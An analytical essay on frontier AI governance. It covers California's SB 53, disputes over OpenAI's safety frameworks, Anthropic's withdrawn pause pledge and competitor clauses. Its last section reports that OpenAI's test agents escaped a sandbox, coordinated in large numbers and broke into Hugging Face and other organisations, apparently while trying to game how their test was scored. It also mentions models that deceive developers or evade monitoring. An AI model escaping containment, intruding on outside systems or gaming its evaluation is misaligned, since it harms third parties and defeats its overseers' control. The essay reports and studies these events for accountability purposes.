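The act gives special protection to staff who work on the risk of critical incidents. Their employer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager about a violation of the act or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share the reports every quarter with their directors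 and officers, except any whom a report accuses.

Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that narrowed who the law protects. An engineer who sees a hurried test but has no part in managing risk must rely on California's general whistleblower law. The new protections also do not cover talking to the press. To be protected, the people who told the Washington Post about the single week of GPT-4o tests would have had to go to the attorney general or a manager.

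Only the attorney general can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Injured members of the public, competitors and watchdog groups cannot sue under the reporting rules.

### Rules that a company writes for itself

The act sets no general standard for how safe a model must be. Each large developer chooses its own rules, and the state can punish it for breaking them or for making materially false or misleading statements about following them. Legislators therefore don't have to choose tests that could be out of date within a year. The attorney general can also hold a company to the rules it chose, whereas nobody could enforce the Seoul commitments.

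But the company still controls that standard. A precise promise is easier to break than a vague one, so the law gives companies a reason to write vaguely. The low scores in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* suggest that many companies had promised little to begin with.

A developer may also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. On a plain reading, a company could loosen a rule on Monday because a competitor was about to launch, release its own model on Tuesday, and explain the change nearly a month later. The transparency report due at release might reveal the change, but the act does not require the company to wait before releasing a model under the looser rule.

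Verification is another weakness. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions. ARI is an advocacy group that wants stronger federal rules, but events so far support its objection, since the best-known allegations under the act came from the Midas Project, a nonprofit that compares what AI companies publish with what they promised.

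### The complaint over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February 2026. In the *GPT-5.3-Codex* system card, the company treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level.

Within days the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its own Preparedness Framework, and therefore California law. The framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, to stop them from deceiving their developers, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

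OpenAI replied that the safeguards are needed only when high cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that the Safety Advisory Group and other internal experts agreed. OpenAI admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures.

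Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and wrote that the rule "doesn't look ambiguous to me". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out long-range autonomy, because an earlier and weaker OpenAI model already led the rankings for completing tasks on its own. It added that a company should clarify an unclear rule before a release.

The argument about timing is the stronger one. OpenAI explained its reading in the document that accompanied the model, when it already knew which reading it needed. The reading could still be right, and a court might accept it. Ambiguity would probably help OpenAI more against a charge of making misleading statements, because the act excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith but has no such exception to the duty to follow the framework.

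The case also shows that a company can have an incentive to choose the lower risk rating when it is unsure. OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by rating the model High without being certain. A less careful company could have rated the model Medium while it waited for proof, and avoided the dispute.

The link to competition is weak. Nolan describes the model as part of an effort to regain the lead in AI coding, where Anthropic was a main rival, but cites no evidence that OpenAI skipped the safeguards to save time. California's attorney general would not confirm or deny an investigation. Fortune (2026) reported that after the hack in July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misaligned models, this time for models used on a large scale inside the company.

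### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet its legal duties. OpenAI presents it as its framework under the California act, and it also serves as a public summary of the company's safety rules for the European Union. It covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control, and sets out tiers from one to three for most of them.

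In September the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the act at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that the company had committed to assigning each new model a tier in every category. The system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers. Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, said that under the law it was "totally up to them to choose what the rules are", provided that the company then followed them.

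OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It had assessed the models under the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It described the newer document as an explanation of how its practices fit specific regulations.

This is a reasonable defence for cyberattacks and biological weapons. OpenAI defines the middle biological tier almost exactly like the Preparedness Framework's High threshold, so anyone who knows the High rating can work out the tier. The act requires only a summary of the results and does not prescribe the labels.

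The defence is much weaker for loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not assess as a separate category, according to the Midas Project. The Preparedness Framework does test whether a model can automate AI research, which overlaps with one part of the risk, but the new framework's tiers for loss of control also cover deceiving evaluators and evading monitoring. The act appears to require a summary of the results if OpenAI assigned these tiers internally, and OpenAI may have broken its own framework if it never assigned them.

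Much then depends on how firm the commitment was, and OpenAI qualified it. It wrote that it uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable" and called most of the loss-of-control tiers "exploratory". It also described its work on manipulation as exploratory and gave no three-tier table for it. A judge could find that a company does not break a rule by declining to apply a scale it had described as unfinished, but might also ask why the company offered that scale to meet a legal duty.

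OpenAI's better-known promises are in the Preparedness Framework, the older of its two frameworks. If only the newer one counts as the framework under California law, the attorney general may be unable to penalise OpenAI for breaking the older one. But OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, which supports treating both as binding. In either case, OpenAI would remain liable for materially misleading claims about how it manages catastrophic risk.

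The attorney general sued OpenAI over the July hack on 16 November 2026. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims, unfair competition and public nuisance, with penalties of $2,500 per violation. Both claims rest on laws much older than SB 53.

### What a million-dollar cap means to a large developer

Sherwood News reported that OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025, according to its chief financial officer. At about $2.3 million an hour, the company would earn the maximum penalty for one violation in roughly 26 minutes. In September 2026 Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported annualised revenue near $70 billion, which would cut the time to under eight minutes. For a company just meeting the law's $500 million threshold, the penalty equals about 17.5 hours of revenue.

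These comparisons show that the company can afford the fine, but not whether breaking the law is profitable, because the company would earn most of its revenue even if it complied. Google's parent, Alphabet, had about $350 billion in revenue in 2024, mostly from advertising, and a late model card would have changed very little of that. The relevant figure is the extra profit from the violation, which could be close to zero if a company omits a table from its system card, or enormous if skipping a required safeguard lets it launch a month before a competitor.

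In the earlier example of two competing companies, each gained $10 million by releasing early. A single $1 million penalty would not change that decision, even if the company were certain to pay it. Eleven such penalties would, but the act does not specify how to count violations. If a court counted one violation for each of the three releases in the September complaint, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. Counting every missing category separately would raise the maximum to $12 million. A finding that a company broke a safety law could also drive away customers or investors, which might worry its leaders more than the fine.

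### Why the law did not cover the July 2026 hack

In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

The definitions explain why. The drafters foresaw cyberattacks by unsupervised models, but the law counts an attack as a catastrophe only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. The hack might have fallen under the rule on deception, but only if the models had deceived OpenAI itself, outside a test meant to provoke deception, and in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A break-in at another company, however serious, does not meet those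 conditions by itself.

The public learned of OpenAI's role because the company disclosed it. On 21 August OpenAI asked California to strengthen the act, which the company had once opposed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, reports that OpenAI wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose confidential information. Such a rule would cover a break-in that killed nobody, but only if it threatened an outside party's confidential data. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI also asked for stronger protection against models that get around a developer's internal security.

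The request came ten days before the legislative session ended. The AI and privacy laws that Newsom signed in September covered subjects such as automated firing decisions and chatbots for children, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. The gap in incident reporting seems to have remained. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a November report for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among California's tasks.

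### The first year of SB 53, and stronger powers elsewhere

Ziosi and colleagues regard SB 53 mainly as a way of gathering evidence. Companies know most about their models, so the state trusts them to choose and disclose their safety practices, while public bodies check their claims. They support this approach but find that California still needs better ways to evaluate models before officials can do much checking. They also consider basic questions unresolved, including how detailed a framework should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or the state's emergency office, and so have a professional stake in how the law works.

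From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for reports from staff. Both summaries will be anonymised, so the public may learn how many incidents occurred but not which company was responsible.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian model but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement, which California included in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53. Wiener has predicted that audits could return in California under its next governor. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order to discourage states from regulating AI. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

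The European Union has much stronger powers than California. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose AI models, evaluate the models itself, and order a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's cap for a single violation.

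## Anthropic's withdrawn pledge to pause, and rules that loosen when a rival moves first

A developer that writes its own safety rules can also withdraw them. In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew the central promise of its main safety policy, to pause whenever its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company had called this promise perhaps the most notable part of the policy.

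### The pledge of September 2023

In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic (2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed its models of the time at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running without human help. At each level, Anthropic had to have safeguards against theft in place before training a model and safeguards against misuse before releasing it.

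Anthropic promised to test its models every three months and whenever their "effective compute" (roughly, the computing power needed to train them without any improvement in methods) had grown fourfold. It designed the tests to trigger somewhat below the real danger point, so that training could overshoot a little without harm. If a test triggered and the next level's safeguards against theft were ready, training could continue. Otherwise Anthropic would pause, and resume only once the safeguards were in place or closer study showed the test was too cautious. It also promised to manage its finances so it could afford a pause.

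Anthropic ruled out competitors' behaviour as an excuse and said it would measure a model's risk against a world without other advanced AI systems. It wrote that if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to". The only exception was an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened imminent global catastrophe. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments and publish its case as far as possible. The board had to approve any amendment, after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic describes as an external body.

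### Earlier changes to the policy

Anthropic loosened parts of the policy before 2026. In October 2024 it doubled the time between tests to six months and admitted that its latest round had run three days late. It argued that the longer interval would prevent rushed tests (Anthropic, 2026). In March 2025 it dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before it developed models at the level below. In May 2025, the month it first applied ASL-3 safeguards to a model, it decided that its ASL-3 security standard need not protect against sophisticated insiders.

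The change to the security standard resembles a safety compromise because Anthropic relaxed a rule just before it took effect. But the company gave a technical reason and did not mention competitors. It said the main danger at ASL-3 came from misuse by large numbers of users, not from theft by a few employees.

The May 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still required the company to pause training if its security was not good enough for the model. However, a footnote contained a competitor clause, which lets a developer relax its safeguards if a rival moves ahead without them. If another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and this posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic "might decide to lower the Required Safeguards". It reasoned that it would add little to the risk. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall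 risk from AI, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic had rejected this excuse in 2023 but now accepted it under certain conditions.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, and the company updated it to version 3.4 in July. The policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference can be large. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that a developer show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal the model. The company itself plans to extend its existing ASL-3 protections to more uses and to share policy recommendations with governments. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry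 recommendations unilaterally.

The conditions for a pause changed as follows:

| | September 2023 | May 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **When Anthropic promises to pause or delay** | Whenever the safeguards for a model's level are not ready | Training: until ASL-3 security is in place. Release: until full or equivalent temporary safeguards are in place | Only for "highly capable" models, and only if Anthropic has a clear lead or all relevant competitors have strong safeguards |
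| **If a close competitor is careless** | The promise stands, except in an extreme emergency | Anthropic may lower its safeguards | No promise to delay |

"Highly capable" is a demanding standard. A model meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been much slower without AI tools. The older editions required stronger safeguards for a model that could help a science graduate make a biological weapon, and a pause if those safeguards were missing. Anthropic still promises to maintain safeguards for such models but no longer promises to pause if they prove inadequate.

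The new promises to delay also do not cover a close race in which one competitor is careless, when competitive pressure is likely to be strongest. Anthropic remains free to pause in that situation, and added a sentence saying so in April 2026. It says it would "strongly consider" pausing.

Anthropic replaced the old pledge with a promise to explain itself more often. It must now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap with nonbinding goals for security, alignment, safeguards and policy, and report on whether it meets them. Every three to six months it must publish a Risk Report on its released models and some it uses only internally, and state whether it thinks their benefits justify the risks. At least 200 employees receive an unredacted copy. Outside experts have to review a report only if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that matters for judging the risk, although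 the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request a review at any time.

One of the new rules is stricter than what it replaced. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that competitors would pose much of the risk anyway, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report, along with the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy. If the industry-wide risk is high, the company must also publish how its safeguards compare with those of competitors, what benefits it expects from continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. The 2025 footnote required none of these disclosures.

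### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) defended the rewrite in a post published the day it took effect, arguing that its tests had been less decisive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial it supported gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Governments had also acted slowly, and US federal policy had turned towards competitiveness and growth.

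Some safeguards might also be impossible for one company to achieve. Anthropic cited a report from RAND, a research institute, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. The company could have kept its pledge in name by defining the higher safety levels loosely enough that it could meet them, but it thought this would undermine the spirit of the policy.

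In the policy itself, Anthropic puts more weight on competitors and publicly links its decision to them. It argues that the danger to society depends on all developers together. It says that if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence policy.

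The RAND finding is a good reason to revise the highest security requirements, but it doesn't explain why Anthropic withdrew the whole pledge. Anthropic says it met the ASL-3 standard at a reasonable cost. It could have kept the pledge for the levels that one company can reach alone and withdrawn it only for the rest.

### The critics' case, and the replies

Critics can also point out that Anthropic foresaw much of this difficulty. In its 2023 announcement, Anthropic warned that ASL-4 safeguards might depend on solving open research problems, and said the policy implicitly required a temporary pause if safety work fell behind. In 2026, the company treated the likelihood of failing to meet a standard as a reason to drop that requirement.

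Anthropic's best reply is that it had expected others to act by now. It had hoped the world would clearly see the dangers by the time models reached the higher levels, and that governments would help with safeguards no company could build alone. Governments have mostly not helped. But if the pledge depended on government action, Anthropic should have said so at the time, and its 2023 policy did not make that action a condition.

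Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, uses the Midas Project's records of policy changes to argue that companies set aside their own rules when those rules conflict with a release. She cites Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht, who predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because investors and suppliers of computing power would not tolerate rules that reduced their returns. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, partly supported this view when he told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

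Holden Karnofsky, who helped to design the original policy, defended the change on different grounds, saying that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". A company that must stop work if a test result is too high has a strong reason to find the result acceptable. Karnofsky did not think that Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. But two weeks before the rewrite, the company decided that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

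Karnofsky's point is a serious objection to letting a company grade its own models, but a weaker one to the pause, because an independent tester would not feel the same pressure. Gallagher favours having outsiders set the standards as well, and compares this with financial reporting, where an independent board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees the board.

Gallagher also accuses Anthropic of keeping its strictest promises where the law could not enforce them. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, the company published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties. She calls the framework much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk levels. Anthropic says in the Responsible Scaling Policy that it wants to keep that policy focused on the worst risks and deal with legal requirements elsewhere.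 Separating the two may be sensible, but it probably left California with little power to object when Anthropic withdrew the pledge.

It is too early to call the rewrite a safety compromise. Changing a rule creates no risk until the company trains or releases a model that the old rule would have held back. Outsiders may struggle to tell when that happens, because Anthropic never fully defined the safeguards for ASL-4.

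### Competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI added a competitor clause to its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements, provided that it does four things:

- check thoroughly that the risks have in fact changed;
- tell the public that it is changing its requirements;
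- conclude that the change will not make severe harm meaningfully more likely overall;
- keep its safeguards at a "more protective" level, presumably compared with the competitor's.

The clause drew immediate criticism (Fortune, 2025). Its best feature is the promise of public acknowledgement, which would at least let outsiders contest the decision. But OpenAI judges for itself whether it has met each condition, and the announcement does not define a meaningful increase in risk. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

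Google DeepMind said in the February 2025 edition of its Frontier Safety Framework that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It could therefore cite the general state of the industry, whereas OpenAI can relax its rules only after a competitor releases a particular kind of system. Anthropic's 2025 footnote fell between the two in breadth, since it could apply before a competitor released anything, but only if that competitor posed a serious risk to the world.

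Some companies have no rule that such a clause could relax. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, compared the policies of twelve developers. Nine included conditions for halting a release, and eight included conditions for halting development. Anthropic's policy included both, but the company replaced it two months later.

No developer is publicly known to have invoked a competitor clause, and OpenAI has promised to announce it if it does. When Anthropic rewrote its policy, it did not claim that the conditions in its footnote had been met. As late as July 2026, it wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones continue, had "not yet arisen". It therefore withdrew the pledge because of what it expected competitors to do, which made the footnote unnecessary. Companies can also get the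 same freedom by interpreting an ambiguous rule, as OpenAI did when it decided that GPT-5.3-Codex did not need certain safeguards. It did not need the competitor clause to do so.

### Five developers and half a percentage point each

Competitor clauses rest on a claim about marginal risk, the risk one developer's action adds to what would exist without it. Suppose, for example, that five developers each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a serious accident, and each calls its share negligible. Together they add about 2.5 points a year, or roughly a 22 percent chance of at least one accident in ten years. If the accident would kill 10,000 people, each developer adds 50 expected deaths a year.

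The philosopher Jonathan Glover attacked this kind of reasoning in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). He imagined a hundred bandits who raid a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. At first each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later the bandits grow uneasy about the harm they cause, so each takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager can notice losing one bean, but they all still go hungry. Glover concluded that a person is responsible for a fraction of the harm even if that fraction is too small for anyone to perceive.

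Glover's argument defeats the word "negligible", but not the idea of measuring marginal risk. In this example, honest marginal accounting gives each developer half a point, and the five shares add up to the whole danger. The harder case arises when a developer claims that its withdrawal would change nothing, because its customers would go elsewhere. Starting from 2.5 points, the effect of one developer's pause depends on what its customers do:

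| After one developer pauses | Yearly risk | Effect of the pause |
|---|---|---|
| Its customers do without | 2.0 points | Risk falls by a fifth |
| All its customers move to equally risky competitors | 2.5 points | No change |
| All its customers move to competitors twice as risky | 3.0 points | Risk rises by a fifth |

More generally, suppose a share *s* of the paused developer's business moves to competitors that are *r* times as risky. The total risk is then 2.0 + 0.5 × *s* × *r* points, so a pause reduces risk whenever *s* × *r* is less than 1. If 60 percent of the business moves to competitors that are one and a half times as risky, the total falls only from 2.5 to 2.45 points.

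### When "someone else will" is a good argument

If all the customers move to equally risky competitors, each of the five developers can truthfully say that its own pause would achieve nothing, even though together they create the entire risk. Derek Parfit illustrated this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter makes a difference to whether the victim dies, but it would be absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. Parfit argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together cause harm.

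But Parfit thought that people should take into account what others will do. In another of his examples, four rescuers are needed to save a hundred trapped miners. A fifth is willing to replace any who leaves, and one of the four could save ten other people elsewhere. That rescuer should go, because the miners will survive anyway. "Someone else will" is a good argument here because the replacement is certain and the rescuer leaves to save more lives.

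For a developer, the argument succeeds if competitors would take over the dangerous activity, its own restraint would not influence them, and continuing does enough good to justify taking part. It fails if any of these is untrue. Customers may wait for a safer product, or a pause may persuade other companies or governments to act. A developer might also do as much good with safety research on its existing models as by releasing a new one.

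Anthropic's case is plausible on the first condition but weak on influence. In defending its policy, the company claimed that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its own. If its promises influenced competitors in 2023, its retreat in 2026 could do so too. As for doing good, Anthropic says that staying at the frontier lets it do safety research and shape policy. This may be true, but every developer has a commercial reason to believe something similar about itself.

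Competitor clauses can also let risk rise in small steps. Suppose that the five developers begin with good safeguards and each add 0.1 points of risk, for a total of 0.5. One abandons its safeguards, and its share rises to 0.5. The other four then follow in turn, each adding 0.4 points and citing the competitors that have already done so. The first to follow raises the total risk by 44 percent and the last by only 19 percent, because the total is higher by then. Each can describe its own step as more marginal than the one before, although the total ends up five times as high as it began. OpenAI's condition that its safeguards remain more protective would limit the damage, but not by much if each company only had to be slightly better than the last.

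A fixed baseline would prevent this. Anthropic's 2023 policy had one, since it left other companies' models out of the comparison. METR notes that OpenAI also has one in its test for biological risk, which measures a model's help against the tools available in 2021. But OpenAI's competitor clause refers only to the "overall risk", which competitors may already have increased.

### What Anthropic owes for a broken promise

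The rewrite meets Bovens's definition of accountability only in part. Anthropic explained the change publicly in detail and admitted that parts of its original plan had failed. It also had an internal forum to answer to, because its rules required the board to approve the change after consulting the trust. But outsiders had no chance to object before the change, since the company announced the new version on the day it took effect. It is also hard to identify any consequence for the people who made the decision.

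Anthropic was at least open about withdrawing its pledge, which has value because it let people know they could no longer rely on it. xAI, by contrast, published a rule in August 2025 against releasing any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later, according to Gallagher, it released a coding model with a score of 71.9 percent and argued that the rule did not apply to a model designed for coding.

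However, honesty about breaking a promise does not cancel the promise. Ordinarily only the person who received a promise can release someone from it, but Anthropic released itself. Anthropic can reply that it had always reserved the right to amend the policy. That is a fair defence against a charge of deception, but the company had also said it expected most changes to be incremental. A pledge to pause is mainly useful when a pause would hurt the company that made it. If the company can withdraw the pledge as that moment approaches, competitors and governments have little reason to plan around it.

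The people who relied on the pledge have different claims. Some employees may have joined Anthropic because of it. Anthropic owes them notice, a chance to object, and freedom to criticise the decision in public. In its policy, Anthropic promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop staff from raising safety concerns. But its reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, so it doesn't cover an employee's concern that the policy itself has become too weak.

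Customers lost less when Anthropic withdrew its pledge, and many benefit if new models arrive without interruption. Anthropic owes those who chose Claude because of the pledge a plain account of how far its safeguards fall short of what it recommends for the industry. It has promised to publish this account in its Risk Reports.

Lawmakers probably have the strongest claim. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes frameworks like Anthropic's as a foundation for the laws in California, New York and the European Union. When lawmakers let companies write their own rules, the best-known examples included a promise to stop. Anthropic owes them early warning of such changes and real support for binding rules to replace the promise it withdrew. It does call for outside bodies to judge whether developers' safety arguments are good enough, and its roadmap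 includes a plan to propose regulations that become stricter as risks grow.

Anthropic should also answer to governments for its 2024 promise in Seoul to stop if it could not keep a model's risks below its own thresholds. It said in its 2025 policy that the policy helped satisfy that commitment. The Seoul promise had no exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could argue that it has only changed its thresholds, but if it now regards the Seoul promise as conditional too, it should tell the governments that received the promise.

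## The Hugging Face attack and California's lawsuit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's systems. California sued OpenAI over the break-in four months later.

The agents ran on a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 and a more capable one that OpenAI had not released, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). They were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, an isolated test environment. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another and about 700 of them joined the attack, which lasted about two and a half days.

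### Who found out, and when

OpenAI did not notice the attack while it was happening. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face. TNOnline's *Estado da Califórnia processa OpenAI após 80 incidentes de cibersegurança* (2026) reports that Hugging Face announced on 16 July that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, and that OpenAI made its own statement days later. OpenAI had concluded on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible.

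California alleges that OpenAI's agents had already obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June, IBTimes UK reports. A Bulgarian news report, *Калифорния съди OpenAI*, lists Australia's health service among the targets and says the case became known over the summer.

Two other developers disclosed break-ins by their own models. Anthropic said on 30 July that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Meta announced a similar case a week later. It blamed a "misconfiguration" during testing by Irregular, a company it had hired, according to an Associated Press report carried by SHOOTonline.

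| Case (all 2026) | Incident | Discovery and notice to those affected | Public disclosure | Who disclosed it first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenAI:** Hugging Face | 11–13 July | Hugging Face informed OpenAI, which linked the attack to its agents on 20 July | 16 July (Hugging Face), 21 July (OpenAI) | The victim |
| **OpenAI:** Australian government websites | June | OpenAI or a third party identified it after the July attack | Summer | – |
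| **Anthropic:** three organisations | From April | – | 30 July | Anthropic |
| **Meta:** another company | – | – | 6 August | Meta |

A dash marks a detail that these news reports do not give.

OpenAI's disclosure was only partly voluntary, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. But OpenAI identified itself as the source within a day of making the connection. Anthropic and Meta appear to have come forward without pressure from a victim or journalist, but they did so nine and sixteen days after OpenAI. Anthropic's earliest incident was by then at least three months old. OpenAI's admission may have prompted both companies to search their records, or it may have made an admission they were already considering less damaging, since the third company to confess attracts less attention than the first.

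The Australian case is the most troubling for OpenAI because if the company had caught the incident in June, it would have known weeks before the Hugging Face attack that its agents could reach other organisations' systems.

### What OpenAI published and what outsiders examined

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, published their own, according to Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the company had also commissioned and published an independent report, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

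METR counted more than 70,000 messages from the agents, which it could hardly have done without OpenAI's records. It used the records to investigate why the agents acted as they did, and concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test was scored. Outsiders had far less access to the hurried tests of GPT-4o.

But METR was investigating the agents' conduct. To judge the company's conduct, a forum would also need to know who approved the test environment, whether anyone had warned that it was weak, and how managers responded to any warning. An investigator who works with a developer's consent cannot insist on seeing records that would show this.

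California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has the legal power to demand them. *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (L.A. Times, 2026) reports that he opened a formal investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena, though IBTimes UK dates the subpoena to October. His office says that OpenAI responded with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected incidents only in general terms. If that is accurate, OpenAI gave METR better evidence than it gave the state. Pusateri says that OpenAI has dealt constructively with Bonta's office and will continue to.

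### What California alleges

Bonta sued the non-profit OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026. According to Rijo's *California sues OpenAI, says it lost control of AI agents* (2026), the Foundation can appoint and remove the company's board and is responsible for reviewing its safety practices. The suit also names 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later. The state makes its allegations "based on information and belief", as the Raines did in their suit over GPT-4o.

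The state's central claim is that the attack was "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew its models were skilled at hacking and could behave deceptively, yet tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. In the weeks before the attack, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed" signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organisations' resources. The state also accuses the company of breaking its internal policies and pressing ahead despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak.

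The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two different failures. OpenAI's staff made a safety compromise if they saw the signs and continued. If nobody saw them, it was a mistake, though it may have begun with a decision to leave too few people watching the tests. The state can sue without settling which happened, but the answer matters a great deal for deciding whom to blame.

Bonta attributes the alleged failures to a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". To show a motive, the state traces OpenAI's change from a non-profit to a commercial company, according to Rijo. It quotes a 2017 internal message suggesting that OpenAI "just flip to a for-profit", and notes SoftBank's $40 billion investment. These facts show an interest in money, but they are poor evidence of competitive pressure on a particular test, because a message about corporate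 structure cannot explain why OpenAI failed to contain its agents nine years later.

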